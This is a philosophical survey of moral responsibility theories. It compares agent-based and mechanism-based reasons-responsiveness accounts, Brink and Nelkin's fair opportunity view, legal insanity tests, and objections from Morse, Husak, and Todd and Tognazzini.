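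McKenna can say that Jones and the man in the locked room both keep their capacities, and leave open whether either could have done otherwise in his actual circumstances. He therefore does not need to distinguish Black from the lock, which makes his treatment of the case easier to defend than Nelkin's. But unlike Nelkin, he cannot simply tell someone who complains of unfair blame that she could have done better.

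### The mechanism theorist's reply

A defender of mechanisms will point out that people don't always use the capacities they have. A woman under hypnosis may be good at weighing reasons, but she isn't using that ability when she does what the hypnotist makes her do. R. Jay Wallace's theory, which requires only the right general capacity, has trouble explaining why she is not responsible. McKenna can avoid this problem because his test removes only interveners who never acted. The hypnotist did act, so he stays in every scenario, and the woman fails the test.

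But Daniel's rage also played a part in what he did. If the test holds fixed only his general capacities, it includes scenarios in which he is calm, and he passes although no reason could have stopped him that evening. If it also holds fixed whatever was at work when he acted, McKenna has to decide which of Daniel's many states were at work and exactly how to describe them. This is the individuation problem again, since we can easily identify Daniel across scenarios but must also specify his condition to apply the test.

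The mechanism theorist can reply that whatever McKenna holds fixed is what she calls the mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces mechanisms this way, picking out from all of Zappa's features the narrower set that led to his playing and calling that set the mechanism. On this understanding, a mechanism is the part of the agent that led to the action.

In *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, Cyr and Tognazzini still think it matters that responsiveness belongs to the mechanism first and to the agent only derivatively. They use this distinction to answer an objection from Yishai Cohen. In a slightly modified version of Cohen's story, people can kill by willing someone's death, and victims can save themselves by willing the attack to fail. Zoe travels back twenty years and wills her younger self to die. The younger Zoe nullifies the attack and seems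 responsible for doing so. But there is no possible scenario in which she lets this attacker kill her, because she would then never grow up to become the attacker. If the attacker were instead a stranger called Amy, such scenarios would be possible, although nothing inside the younger Zoe would be different. Cohen concludes that Fischer and Ravizza cannot both explain responsiveness in terms of possible scenarios and treat it as a matter of what the agent is like inside.

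Cyr and Tognazzini reply that these are facts about Zoe, not about her mechanism. In other circumstances, the same kind of mechanism could lead her to decide to die, for instance if the attacker were an enemy soldier and her death would help her community. They add that, if reactivity is all of a piece, the mechanism need only be able to react to a reason of the same sort as the one Zoe actually had.

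According to one of Cyr and Tognazzini's reviewers, time travel cases would defeat a theory that tested agents directly and did not hold that reactivity is all of a piece. Cyr and Tognazzini answer that, as far as they know, nobody holds such a theory. McKenna's comes close, since it tests the agent and rejects the claim about reactivity. But the reconstructed test can handle Zoe's case, because it lets her surroundings change while her beliefs about the attacker stay the same. In some scenarios she mistakenly thinks the attacker is her older self, and there she could let the attack succeed for whatever reason she actually had to do so. Her case shows that a test should not hold the agent's whole situation fixed, and an agent-based theorist can agree.

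Christopher Franklin objects to Fischer and Ravizza's account on the grounds that agents act through their mechanisms, so if a mechanism is able to do otherwise, the agent who has taken responsibility for it is able to do otherwise too. The account would then require agents to be able to do otherwise, which Fischer and Ravizza say responsibility doesn't require. Cyr and Tognazzini answer that Franklin confuses having an ability with having a possibility. A poor golfer might hit a hole-in-one without having the ability to hit one.

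This is a good answer to Franklin, but it creates a problem for weak reactivity. If one possible hole-in-one does not show that a golfer has an ability, one possible success in acting on a reason should not show that a mechanism has the ability to react to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza can resist the comparison only by insisting that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. McKenna's demand for a pattern fits the golf example much better, since we would credit a golfer with the ability if he holed the shot in many different winds.

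### Whether unrealised possibilities can matter

McKenna and Fischer and Ravizza agree that only the actual sequence matters to responsibility, yet they all appeal to scenarios that never happened. Carolina Sartorio argues that these two commitments conflict. She imagines that Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for similar reasons, but would have done so even if he had learned of such children. A reasons-responsive theory implies that Frank acts freely and Insensitive Frank does not. But Sartorio's slogan is that there is "no difference in freedom without a difference in the causal sequence," and the two shootings seem to have come about in the same way.

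Hu calls this the challenge of irrelevance and thinks Sartorio's version depends too heavily on the unclear notion of an actual sequence. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that being responsive is itself an actual fact about Frank's mechanism, and the argument may then become a dispute about the word "actual." Hu restates the challenge in terms of explanation, as three claims that cannot all be true.

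1. Being responsive to reasons is essential to being responsible for an action.
2. Responsiveness, understood as a disposition that the person did not manifest, is irrelevant to the causal explanation of what she did.
3. A fact that is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an action is irrelevant to whether the person is responsible for it.

The second claim is appealing because of cases like a fragile glass that falls and does not break. Its fragility seems to play no part in explaining why it survived. Similarly, Frank's willingness to spare a father of five seems to play no part in explaining why he shot a man without children. The third claim, which Hu takes from David Palmer by way of Fischer, offers a simple explanation of why Black is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility, which is that he is irrelevant to explaining the shot. Anyone who relies on that explanation, whether she favours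 agents or mechanisms, has to give up one of the other two claims.

Hu extends the challenge even to Nelkin, who rejects Frankfurt's argument and so does not need the third claim to explain it. Hu draws on a hypothesis from Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson, who suggest that when we hold someone responsible, we judge that her motives played a significant part in explaining what she did. Excuses such as "I was forced" work by offering a different explanation. If this is right, and responsiveness explains nothing, it is hard to see why Nelkin should care about it either.

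One reply is that the scenarios are only evidence. Cyr and Tognazzini distinguish what must be present whenever a person is responsible from what makes her responsible. Any fragile glass, for instance, would break in some possible scenarios, but it is fragile because of its actual structure. They think possible scenarios should not be prominent in an actual-sequence theory. This reply helps only if Frank has some actual feature, comparable to the structure of the glass, that the scenarios are evidence of.

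### Sartorio's actual causes

Sartorio looks for that feature in what caused the shooting. In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), she argues that the causes of a free action include the absence of reasons against it as well as the reasons for it. Frank shot partly because he wanted revenge and partly because there were no dependent children. The absence of children did not help cause Insensitive Frank's shooting, since he would not have cared about them, so the two shootings have different causes. Sartorio applies the same idea to addiction. An addict and an ordinary user may both take a drug because they strongly want it, but the ordinary user is also responding to the absence of certain emergencies, and the addict is not, or not as much.

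Sartorio doesn't need to test a mechanism, so she doesn't have to say where one mechanism ends and another begins. She can also require a pattern, in which the reasons and absences of reasons that caused the action fit together in an understandable way.

Sartorio's account depends on a particular view of causation. The review of *Causation and Free Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists its features. Absences can be causes, a cause of a cause need not cause the final effect, and whether one thing causes another can depend on factors outside both. She also holds that a cause makes a difference to its effect, but in a weak sense that allows that the effect could have happened without it. This matters in Frankfurt cases. If a neuroscientist stood ready to make Frank shoot, Frank would have shot even a father of five, so the shooting did not depend on the absence of children. Sartorio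 must still say that the absence was a cause. Similarly, in a familiar example, a girl breaks a window with a stone while her friend waits to throw another if she doesn't. The girl's stone causes the window to break, although the window would have broken without it.

Moya Espí objects in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals* that counting absences as causes is highly contentious. Hu worries that far too many absences would count. If someone stays at home for the weekend because no interesting films are showing, it seems equally true that she stays because no violent intruders are driving her out, and it is hard to find a principle that counts the first absence as a cause but not the second.

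It is also hard to tell which absences were causes. The natural reason for saying that the absence of children moved Frank, but not Insensitive Frank, is that Frank would have held back if there had been children. But this is false when the neuroscientist is standing by, so we have to say that Frank would have held back if there had been children and the neuroscientist had been away. McKenna appeals to the same kind of scenario. Sartorio allows that counterfactual facts can matter if they help to make the causal facts what they are. Her disagreement with McKenna is then about whether counterfactual facts bear on freedom directly or through causes, and her theory may rely on them more than it first seemed to.

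### Responsiveness in the agent's own motives

Hu answers the challenge by rejecting the claim that unmanifested responsiveness explains nothing, and he does so without treating absences as causes. He starts from David Lewis's proposal that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This standard is easy to meet, but Hu warns against making it too easy. If it were enough to say what would have happened in other circumstances, Black would help to explain Jones's shot, and Frankfurt's argument would fail. Citing responsiveness must therefore give some information about what actually led to the action.

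Hu finds this difference in the person's beliefs and desires. Frank shot partly because he believed that Furt should be killed, and he would have abandoned this belief if he had learned that Furt had five dependent children. Insensitive Frank had a belief with the same kind of content but would have kept it whatever he learned. Many philosophers identify a belief partly by its typical causes and effects, including how it changes in response to evidence. On that view, the two men acted on different sorts of belief, much as a patient who cannot stop believing that an impostor has replaced his friend is in a different state from someone who has made an ordinary mistake. Their actions therefore have different causal histories, even if absences are never causes.

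This is the simpler answer, and it also explains why Black is different, since he is no part of what Jones believed or wanted. But it depends on that view of belief, and someone who thinks a belief is the same however stubbornly a person holds it will not accept that the two histories differ.

If Hu is right, we also have a better way than intuition to decide what a test should hold fixed. It should hold fixed the states that explain the action, along with their sensitivity to reasons. Daniel's rage helps to explain why he threw the violin, so scenarios in which he is calm are irrelevant, and he did not respond to reasons when he threw it. (He may still be responsible for letting himself get so angry.) Agent-based theorists have to accept this too, because Daniel's good sense on other days does not explain why he threw the violin.

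The choice between agents and mechanisms makes more difference when an action comes from habit. Suppose that a driver takes her usual route home without thinking and speeds past a school. Her habit alone may be quite insensitive to reasons, since it would take her past at the same speed whether or not the school was open. But she is watching the road and would brake if she saw a child, so it is natural to say that she is responsive even though her habit is not. A mechanism theorist can get the same result by counting her watchfulness as part of the mechanism, provided that it is actually guiding her driving. If she were too absorbed in a phone call to notice a child, the mechanism theorist could not count it, and an agent-based theorist would need to explain how a capacity for attention that she was not using could give her control over her speed.

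## Brink and Nelkin on normative competence and fair opportunity

An agent-based theorist who thinks that the distracted driver controls her speed must explain how a capacity can matter when its owner is not using it. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, base their theory on the idea that unused capacities can matter. They hold that a wrongdoer is responsible if she had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. This opportunity depends on her abilities and the pressure she was under, and a person can have it without taking it.

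### From excuses to fair opportunity

Brink and Nelkin want to explain accountability, the kind of responsibility that makes resentment and punishment fitting. Gary Watson distinguishes it from attributability, which requires only that an action reflect the quality of the agent's will. Suppose a man injures a neighbour out of malice, but a serious mental illness has left him unable to make competent decisions. The injury is attributable to him, but he is not accountable for it. The neighbour's resentment will probably fade when she learns of the illness, though she may still have hard feelings.

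Brink and Nelkin draw their evidence from excuses. Like Strawson, they think that resentment is fitting if and only if its target is responsible, but they add that it is fitting because the target is responsible. Our habits of excusing people are therefore a fallible guide to what responsibility requires. An excuse differs from a justification. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard has a justification, since breaking in is not wrong in those conditions. A man who breaks in during a psychotic episode does wrong but has an excuse.

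Some excuses, such as insanity and immaturity, are based on a problem with the person's capacities, and others are based on her situation. If robbers threaten to hurt a woman's son unless she drives their getaway car, her capacities may be intact, but she has no fair chance to use them. Brink and Nelkin therefore divide fair opportunity into two conditions.

- Normative competence is the ability to recognise and respond to reasons. It combines a cognitive capacity to recognise wrongdoing with a volitional capacity to conform to that recognition, and they treat these as equally important.
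- Situational control is freedom from outside pressure, such as duress, that would deny a competent agent a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already proposed that we should punish only people who had normal capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to exercise them. Hart treated fair opportunity as the second of these conditions, but Brink and Nelkin use it to explain both. They considered giving this role to control, the central idea in Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but they think control matters at least partly because it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control. The same unfairness explains why we object to retroactive laws, which punish people for breaking rules that did not yet exist. It also explains what is wrong with strict liability crimes, for which a court can convict someone who did everything she could to obey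 the law.

Brink and Nelkin add that a person has a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing only if she could have done otherwise. They mean this in Nelkin's sense, in which an intervener like Black, who never steps in, does not take away any of the person's abilities.

### Having a capacity without using it

A wrongdoer can be excused for lacking a capacity, but not for failing to use one he has. We blame the weak-willed shoplifter for giving in to his desire to steal because he could have resisted it. If responsibility required the proper use of both capacities, nobody could be responsible for doing wrong, because anyone who used both would have seen the reason not to do it and acted on that reason. Henry Sidgwick raised a similar objection to Kant. If we are autonomous only when we follow the principles of practical reason, then only upright conduct is autonomous, and no criminal is responsible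 for his crime. Brink and Nelkin think Kant should have defined autonomy as the capacity to follow those principles.

They treat failures of recognition in the same way. If someone could easily have seen that her joke would humiliate a colleague but didn't stop to think, her failure to see it does not excuse her.

To determine how much capacity a responsible person needs, Brink and Nelkin adapt Fischer and Ravizza's strong, moderate and weak grades of responsiveness, applying them to agents. They reject the strong grade because it would excuse the weak-willed, and the weak grade because a person could meet it by responding in a single extreme circumstance. They conclude that responsibility probably requires some form of moderate responsiveness, but they define this differently from Fischer and Ravizza. On their definition, a moderately responsive agent regularly recognises sufficient reasons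 to act and conforms her behaviour to them. They also reject Fischer and Ravizza's separate asymmetry about moral reasons.

The word "regularly" is deliberately vague. A shoplifter who holds back in 60 of 100 scenarios seems to do so regularly enough, but the definition leaves open whether 40 would be too few. Calling the two capacities equally important also does not settle whether a person must use each successfully as often as the other.

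Regularity also differs from the intelligible pattern McKenna wants, since even Edwina would regularly help in a town full of Yankees fans. Brink and Nelkin could answer that she isn't conforming her behaviour to the reason if she also needs to see a cap, but their standard would then depend on how her successes fit together, not only on how many there are.

Brink and Nelkin argue briefly that responsibility and excuse depend on the agent's capacities, not those of her mechanisms, and refer to Nelkin and McKenna for a fuller defence. Our practice of excusing people supports them up to a point, since we ask whether the defendant could have restrained himself, not whether some process inside him could have. But we ask whether he could have done so when he acted, so an agent-based theory that relies on this practice cannot appeal to Daniel's good sense on other days.

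### Two objections to "all of a piece"

Fischer and Ravizza set a lower standard for acting on reasons than for recognising them, and this depends on their claim that reactivity is "all of a piece". Brink and Nelkin object first that the same reasoning would apply to receptivity. If acting on one reason shows a general power to act on reasons, then recognising one reason should show a general power to recognise them. Weak receptivity would then be enough for responsibility, which Fischer and Ravizza deny.

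Fischer and Ravizza can reply to this parity objection that returning a wallet is the same act whatever the reason for it, while seeing one reason is not the same as seeing another. The objection is therefore not decisive by itself, but they do need to defend this difference. They cannot simply observe that a person who can do something once is able to do it, since that would be equally true of recognising reasons.

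The second objection is that weak reactivity doesn't entail moderate reactivity. Brink and Nelkin imagine an agoraphobe, much like Mele's, who would leave home only under an imminent threat of death. She is weakly reactive but does not regularly act on her reasons to go out, and they see no reason to rule out such a person by stipulation.

This example also counters the defence based on the wallet. Walking through the front door is the same act whether the agoraphobe does it to escape a fire or to visit a friend, but the two reasons differ in how much fear they can overcome. A theory based only on the act omits this obstacle, and volitional capacities are largely capacities for dealing with obstacles. These capacities can be as uneven as anyone's grasp of reasons. For example, a woman with a severe fear of heights may keep every resolution she makes at ground level and still freeze halfway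 up a ladder.

### Kant's gallows and Morse's gun

Kant gives a famous argument for the opposite view in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A man says that his lust is irresistible whenever the opportunity arises. Kant asks whether he would still give in if he were to be hanged immediately afterwards on a gallows outside the house. Obviously he would control himself. Stephen Morse, a criminal law theorist and forensic psychologist, used a similar example in 2002. An addict may say that he cannot resist his cravings, but he will resist them if someone threatens to shoot him for giving in.

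Brink and Nelkin reply that these examples establish only weak reactivity. If an addict could resist only under a threat to his life, they think he is not responsible, or at least not fully responsible, for giving in without one. The state might still detain him if he were dangerous, but it would be wrong to blame and punish him.

A defender of Kant could say that the addict was able to resist but lacked an incentive. Suppose a woman would hold a scalding pan for ten seconds to save her child's life. Perhaps it follows that she could also have held it that long to save the soup. Yet nobody would blame her for dropping it when only the soup was at stake, because it would be unfair to expect her to bear so much pain for so little. Brink and Nelkin can therefore excuse the addict without settling whether he was able to resist. They can say that he lacked a fair opportunity to resist if doing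 so would have taken extraordinary effort.

Brink and Nelkin also answer Morse's doubts about whether the idea of an irresistible urge makes sense. Mele had distinguished two ways to defeat a desire. An alcoholic conquers a craving if he simply resists it, and circumvents it if he throws out his drink and stops meeting his old drinking partners. On Mele's account, an urge is irresistible if it is virtually impossible to do either. Brink and Nelkin add that irresistible urges are only one kind of volitional problem. Others are paralysing fear, the listlessness of severe depression, and damage to the prefrontal cortex. Their example of the last is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull, but afterwards had great difficulty acting on his judgments about what he ought to do.

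In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, a review of Brink's later book, Morse (2023) says he used the gun example only to show that addicts respond to incentives, so taking a drug is not like a reflex. He agrees that a test of control should be based on what we can expect of people in ordinary circumstances. This largely ends the dispute about the example, but Morse still thinks that cases of supposed volitional failure are really cognitive failures. In his view, someone with a phobia misjudges the danger, a severely depressed person misjudges her options, and a person with frontal brain damage fails to attend to future consequences.

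If Morse is right, a theory of responsibility may need only one kind of capacity in practice, and there would be little point in arguing about whether reactivity deserves the same standard as receptivity. But his claim about phobias is hard to accept in general. A man who is terrified of flying may know the accident statistics, believe them, and recommend flying to his friends, yet still be unable to board a plane. Morse could reply that panic drives the statistics from the man's mind at the gate, but even if it does, the man's problem is that he cannot hold on to a correct judgment while he is afraid. Brink (2021), in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility*, counts this as a volitional problem because he defines volitional competence as the ability to form intentions based on one's practical judgments and carry them out despite distraction and temptation. To that extent, he and Morse disagree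 about what to call the problem.

### Two legal tests of insanity

The dispute has a practical counterpart in criminal law. The M'Naghten rule, from an English case of 1843, excuses a defendant who could not tell right from wrong when he acted. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute drew up in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, also excuses a defendant whose mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity to conform his conduct to the law. A man who knows he is committing a crime but cannot stop himself is sane under M'Naghten but may be legally insane under the Code.

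The tests differ in two other ways. M'Naghten requires a complete incapacity, while the Code requires only the lack of a substantial capacity. The relevant capacity under M'Naghten is to know that the act was wrong, while under the Code it is to appreciate that it was wrong. Brink and Nelkin concentrate on the volitional part of the Code, which they consider an important advance. They would go further than the Code by not requiring that a disease cause the incapacity, because they think what matters is whether the person had the capacity.

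American law, however, has mostly moved away from volitional tests of insanity. After the trial of John Hinckley, who tried to assassinate President Reagan, the American Psychiatric Association and the American Bar Association recommended abolishing them. Morse notes that only a minority of American jurisdictions have such a test. This is awkward for a theory that treats legal excuses as evidence about responsibility.

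The problem is less serious because Morse does not think that people who cannot control themselves deserve punishment. He says that the law should adopt a separate test of control if we ever learn to define and measure the capacity for self-control, because it would be unfair to punish people who understand what they are doing but find it extremely difficult to stop. He opposes adopting one now because he thinks that nobody can yet apply it reliably and that a good cognitive test already excuses nearly everyone who deserves to be excused.

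Morse illustrates this with Andrea Yates, a Texas mother who drowned her five children because she had the delusion that they would otherwise suffer in hell forever. She was convicted at her first trial, which some people blamed on Texas's lack of a volitional test, but Morse blames its very narrow cognitive test. Yates knew that killing was illegal, but her delusions convinced her that she was doing the right thing. Her second trial ended in an acquittal under the same test. The example supports a broader understanding of cognitive capacity, which Brink and Nelkin also want. It doesn't help with someone like Gage, whose judgments about what he should do may have been sound.

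### How competence and pressure combine

Not every threat provides an excuse. If the robbers threaten to kill the woman's son, and she expects nobody to be hurt in the robbery, driving the car may be the lesser evil and so not wrong. But suppose they threaten only to break his arm, and she knows they intend to shoot a guard. Driving is then wrong, and whether she is excused depends on whether the threat was more than we could expect her to resist. The Model Penal Code's test is whether a person of "reasonable firmness" could have resisted it.

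Brink and Nelkin describe two ways of combining this condition with normative competence. On the independent model, each has a fixed minimum. We assess separately whether the woman had enough competence and enough freedom from pressure, and excuse her if she had too little of either. On the interacting model, how much competence she needs can depend on her situation. Very little may be enough for her to be responsible for an unprovoked assault, since it is obviously wrong and she is under no pressure to commit it. She may need much more if the moral question is difficult or the pressure is strong.

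Brink and Nelkin support the interacting model with the example of teenagers. Teenagers are generally worse than adults at resisting peer pressure, so we may be more willing to excuse a crime that a teenager commits in a group than the same crime by an adult in a group. The independent model can't easily explain this. If the teenager is competent enough to be responsible when he acts alone, and the pressure from his friends is too weak to excuse an adult, he meets both minimums.

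A situation can also damage competence directly. In *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity*, Brink argues that the heat of battle can impair a soldier's normative competence enough to excuse him fully or partly. We could describe this as a lack of competence or as a lack of situational control, but we should not count it twice. The choice matters less on the interacting model, where the question is whether this soldier, under this pressure, had a fair opportunity to act well.

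Small pressures are a harder test. Brink discusses an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson in which seminary students, on their way to give a talk, passed a man slumped in a doorway who seemed to need medical help. Among students who thought they were early, 63 per cent stopped to help, compared with 45 per cent of those who thought they were on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. In another experiment, by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 16 of 18 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up papers, compared with one of 24 who had found nothing.

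If responsible agents must regularly act on sufficient reasons, a critic might say that the late students were not responsible for walking past. Brink sees little reason to deny responsibility in ordinary cases like these, and his distinction between having a capacity and using it supports his view. Being late for a talk is not much of an obstacle, and many of the students might well have stopped if the man had called out to them. The figures also describe groups, so they do not show that any particular student would help on only a tenth of the occasions when he was late. But they do show that how regularly people respond can depend heavily on which situations we count, so a theory that requires regularity must specify which situations are relevant.

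Morse thinks fair opportunity adds nothing to the conditions it is supposed to explain. Once we know someone was competent and free from duress, he says, we know she was responsible, and calling her opportunity fair is like adding the name of a disorder to a complete list of its symptoms. This is a good objection to the independent model. But on the interacting model, we need a way to decide how much competence should make up for how much pressure. Asking what opportunity it would be fair to require gives us one, though not a very precise one.

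### Why responsibility comes in degrees

Each part of fair opportunity comes in degrees. A person can be more or less mature, find a fear more or less paralysing, or face a harder or easier choice. Brink and Nelkin conclude that responsibility does too. Someone whose capacities are seriously impaired but not absent may be partly responsible and deserve some blame, but less than usual.

American criminal law mostly ignores partial impairments of normative competence when deciding guilt. A defendant is either guilty or not guilty, and a partial impairment can usually affect only the sentence. The main exception is provocation, which can reduce an intentional killing from murder to manslaughter. Brink and Nelkin think that leaving all other cases to sentencing is unfair, because some crimes carry mandatory sentences and judges who have discretion may choose not to reduce the sentence. They also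 argue that if a complete lack of competence is relevant to guilt, a partial lack must be relevant too. They would prefer at least a third verdict, guilty but partially responsible.

Treating responsibility as a matter of degree partly answers the complaint about the vague word "regularly". The exact threshold matters less if a tiny difference in responsiveness can make a tiny difference to blame, rather than separating full blame from none. But we still need to know how quickly blame should decrease as responsiveness declines. *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* acknowledges that we often cannot detect small differences in responsibility and would not know how to respond to them if we could. Brink considers systems with several intermediate verdicts. Morse agrees with him about partial responsibility but doubts that courts could manage more than one intermediate verdict.

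It is also unclear what the degrees measure. In his book, Brink connects them with how difficult it was for the person to avoid wrongdoing. Nelkin had pointed out in 2016 that an action can be difficult because it takes great effort or because it requires a great sacrifice. Giving up your seat in a lifeboat is a great sacrifice but might take hardly any effort, while holding a plank position for five minutes takes a lot of effort without sacrificing anything that matters. The woman with the getaway car mainly faces the prospect of sacrifice, whereas the man who is afraid of flying has to make an effort that may be beyond him. Both kinds of difficulty can make it unfair to expect someone to act well, but there may be no single scale for comparing them.

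### Telling "can't" from "won't"

Two people with the same record of giving in to temptation may differ in whether they could have resisted. Morse had argued that we cannot tell an urge that someone could not resist from one that he did not resist. Brink and Nelkin answer that this is a problem about evidence, not about what responsibility requires. They add that the same problem arises for recognition, because we also have to distinguish someone who could not see that an act was wrong from someone who did not bother to think about it. They expect both distinctions to be difficult but possible to draw, and mention physiological tests of emotional sensitivity as one source of evidence.

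Morse rejects the comparison. He says psychologists have many valid tests of cognitive capacities but no accepted test of control that is independent of them. One well-known theory treated self-control as a muscle that tires with use, but later research undermined it. He also warns against trusting addicts when they say they cannot stop, because drug use responds to prices and most addicts quit without professional help.

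Morse may well be right that control is harder to measure, but his evidence about addiction is weaker than it looks, because facts about most addicts don't show whether a particular addict could have stopped. The best evidence is often what a person has already tried. If someone has moved house, changed his friends, given his wages to his sister and still relapsed every time, it is much more plausible that he can neither conquer his craving nor circumvent it. This history doesn't give a court a precise test, but it is far better evidence of what he can normally do than a single success under threat of death would be.

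### Why an unused capacity should matter

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit raise a deeper problem, which would remain even if we could measure capacities perfectly. Suppose two people are tempted to shoplift and have exactly the same capacity to resist. One walks away and the other steals. If something stopped the thief from using his capacity, he seems to have an excuse. If nothing did, his failure looks like a fluke, and it seems unfair to blame him for bad luck. Either way, it is hard to see why his unused capacity should make him blameworthy.

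Comparing people with objects makes this worse. A fragile glass that survives a fall has failed to manifest its fragility, but no one would hold that against the glass. *The 'intelligent' Capacitarian approach to responsible agency* accepts that responsibility requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons, but argues that modelling this capacity on the dispositions of objects faces a "fatal normative objection". As their own solution, McGeer and Pettit propose that we stay sensitive to reasons partly because others expect it of us and hold us to it, so telling someone that she could have done better can help sustain the capacity this remark refers to.

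Brink and Nelkin can also give a simpler reply. If the thief stole a pair of headphones because he wanted them and didn't much care whose they were, his failure was neither a breakdown nor a fluke. This explains the theft without showing that he was unable to resist. It also explains what was bad about his choice, which his capacity does not.

Greenberg, in *‘But What Does that Say About Me?’*, argues that Hart's emphasis on capacities does not explain why negligent conduct reflects badly enough on a person for her to deserve blame, and suggests adding a separate condition about the quality of her will. Brink and Nelkin already have such a condition. They say that accountability requires attributability, and that an action is attributable to someone only if it reflects the quality of her will. This works well for the thief, but it is less clear that it works for the distracted driver, who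 may care a great deal about children and have simply forgotten that she was near a school. Her capacity for attention makes it fair to expect her to slow down, but unless her lapse also shows too little concern for other people, their theory does not explain what she deserves blame for.

### Husak's objection from ignorance

Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's theory overlooks the importance of knowing that you are doing wrong. He imagines two slaveholders in the ancient world with the same capacities and opportunities. One has realised that slavery is wrong but keeps his slaves because he doesn't want to do the work himself. It has never occurred to the other that slavery might be wrong. Husak thinks the first man is more blameworthy, although fair opportunity gives us no way to distinguish them. He makes the same claim about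 two men who take part in forced marriages and two diners who eat octopus and monkey. In each pair, only one believes he is acting wrongly.

This challenges the equal treatment of cognitive and volitional capacities. The first slaveholder recognised a reason and failed to act on it, while the second was able to recognise it but did not. If each man had both capacities, a theory based only on capacities must treat them alike. Husak thinks the first man's failure is worse.

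*Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* replies that moral ignorance excuses only someone who was unable to know better. Ancient slaveholders already recognised the rights of people in their own communities, and needed only to see that it was arbitrary to stop there. Brink thinks they could have seen this with modest reflection, so their ignorance was their own fault. He allows that someone raised in a very closed community that taught him to put its members' interests first might have a blind spot he could not correct.

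Husak grants that the slaveholders were competent but denies that this makes them equally blameworthy. He points out that people constantly plead ignorance and that others often accept it. He once saw an official confront a man for using a phone in a border area where phones were banned, and the man apologised and said that he hadn't known. This example gives Husak little support, because someone can easily be unaware of an arbitrary local rule without any failure of moral understanding. It is much less obvious that we would accept the same plea from a slaveholder.

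Husak also suggests a way for Brink to accept his verdict. Someone who reads a thermometer uses a capacity she already had, but someone who learns Russian gains a new one. Perhaps a profound change in moral outlook is more like learning Russian. The ignorant slaveholder would then lack a capacity that the other man has, and would have an excuse. This would be a major concession, because if every deep moral insight creates a new capacity, then people who lack the insight were never able to use that capacity, and the distinction between having a capacity and using it would nearly disappear on the cognitive side.

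Brink and Nelkin have a better option, because they hold that what a person deserves depends on both how wrong her action was and how responsible she was for it. Criminal law treats a deliberate killing as a worse crime than a negligent one even when both killers are sane and neither was under duress. Similarly, the two slaveholders could be equally responsible, but the one who knowingly enslaves people might do something worse because he shows open contempt for a claim he recognises. The difference will not always be large, since never wondering whether other people have rights can be contemptuous too. But separating wrongness from responsibility would let Brink and Nelkin require the cognitive and volitional capacities equally and still agree with Husak that ignoring a reason one recognises is often worse than failing to recognise it.

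## Agents who are blind or unresponsive to one kind of reason

Whether the ignorant slaveholder could have known better depends on which capacity we mean. He could recognise a wrong done to his neighbours, but it is less obvious that he could recognise the wrong of owning slaves. Even if Brink is right that modest reflection would have revealed that wrong to him, other people might have a blind spot that no amount of reflection would remove.

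### Tony's blind spot

Todd and Tognazzini use the example of Tony, who is blind to one kind of reason, to show that Fischer and Ravizza's definitions require too little for responsibility. Tony slaps you across the face. Your pain is a reason not to slap you, but Tony fails to recognise it as one in every possible scenario in which his actual mechanism operates. He recognises everyone else's pain as a reason, and readily sees, for example, that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that he is not responsible for slapping you, because it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

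Someone might still blame Tony if he acted on a vile motive, so they stipulate that he only wants to amuse his friend. This doesn't help much, since hitting people to amuse a friend is fairly vile. But Brink and Nelkin can allow that the slap is attributable to Tony while denying that he is accountable for it.

Tony nevertheless seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. He recognises pain as a reason in a huge range of scenarios, and they say that regular receptivity leaves room for some mistakes. He is also weakly reactive, since in at least one scenario he refrains from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. If the mechanism is his own, he has guidance control of the slap.

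Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern makes no sense, like that of the ticket buyer who objects to paying $5 million but not $6 million. Todd and Tognazzini answer with a dilemma.

- If Tony's pattern of recognition is understandable, he is responsible for slapping you, although he cannot see your pain as a reason not to.
- If it is not understandable, his mechanism is not regularly receptive, and he is not responsible for anything he does from it. He would then escape responsibility even for slapping Jessica when he knows perfectly well that her pain is a reason not to.

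Both results are hard to accept. Regular receptivity is a property of the whole mechanism, so Fischer and Ravizza have to give the same verdict on both slaps.

### Three repairs

One repair is to claim that receptivity is "all of a piece", as Fischer and Ravizza already claim about reactivity. Anyone who can recognise Jessica's pain as a reason could then also recognise yours, so an agent like Tony would be impossible. Todd and Tognazzini reject this repair because the claim about reactivity is already unpopular and because people seem to have local blind spots.

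A more modest repair is to say that receptivity is "part of a piece", so that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. This has some appeal. If a friend admitted that he should have kept a promise to Jim, simply because it was a promise, but said he couldn't see why a promise to Jill gave him any reason to act, we would suspect him of being obstinate about Jill or of having lied about Jim.

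But as Randolph Clarke pointed out to Todd and Tognazzini, we can rebuild the example with types of reason. In the new version, Tony is blind to everyone's pain but alert to promises, property and every other type of reason, and he is in a situation where pain is the only reason not to act. His receptivity is still regular, but he cannot see that reason.

It is also unclear what makes two reasons the same type. Jim and Jill seem interchangeable because we know nothing about them. If your friend had grown up among people who despised Jill's family, it would be much easier to believe that he did not see why he owed her anything. So whether his promises to Jim and Jill give him one type of reason or two depends on how finely we sort reasons.

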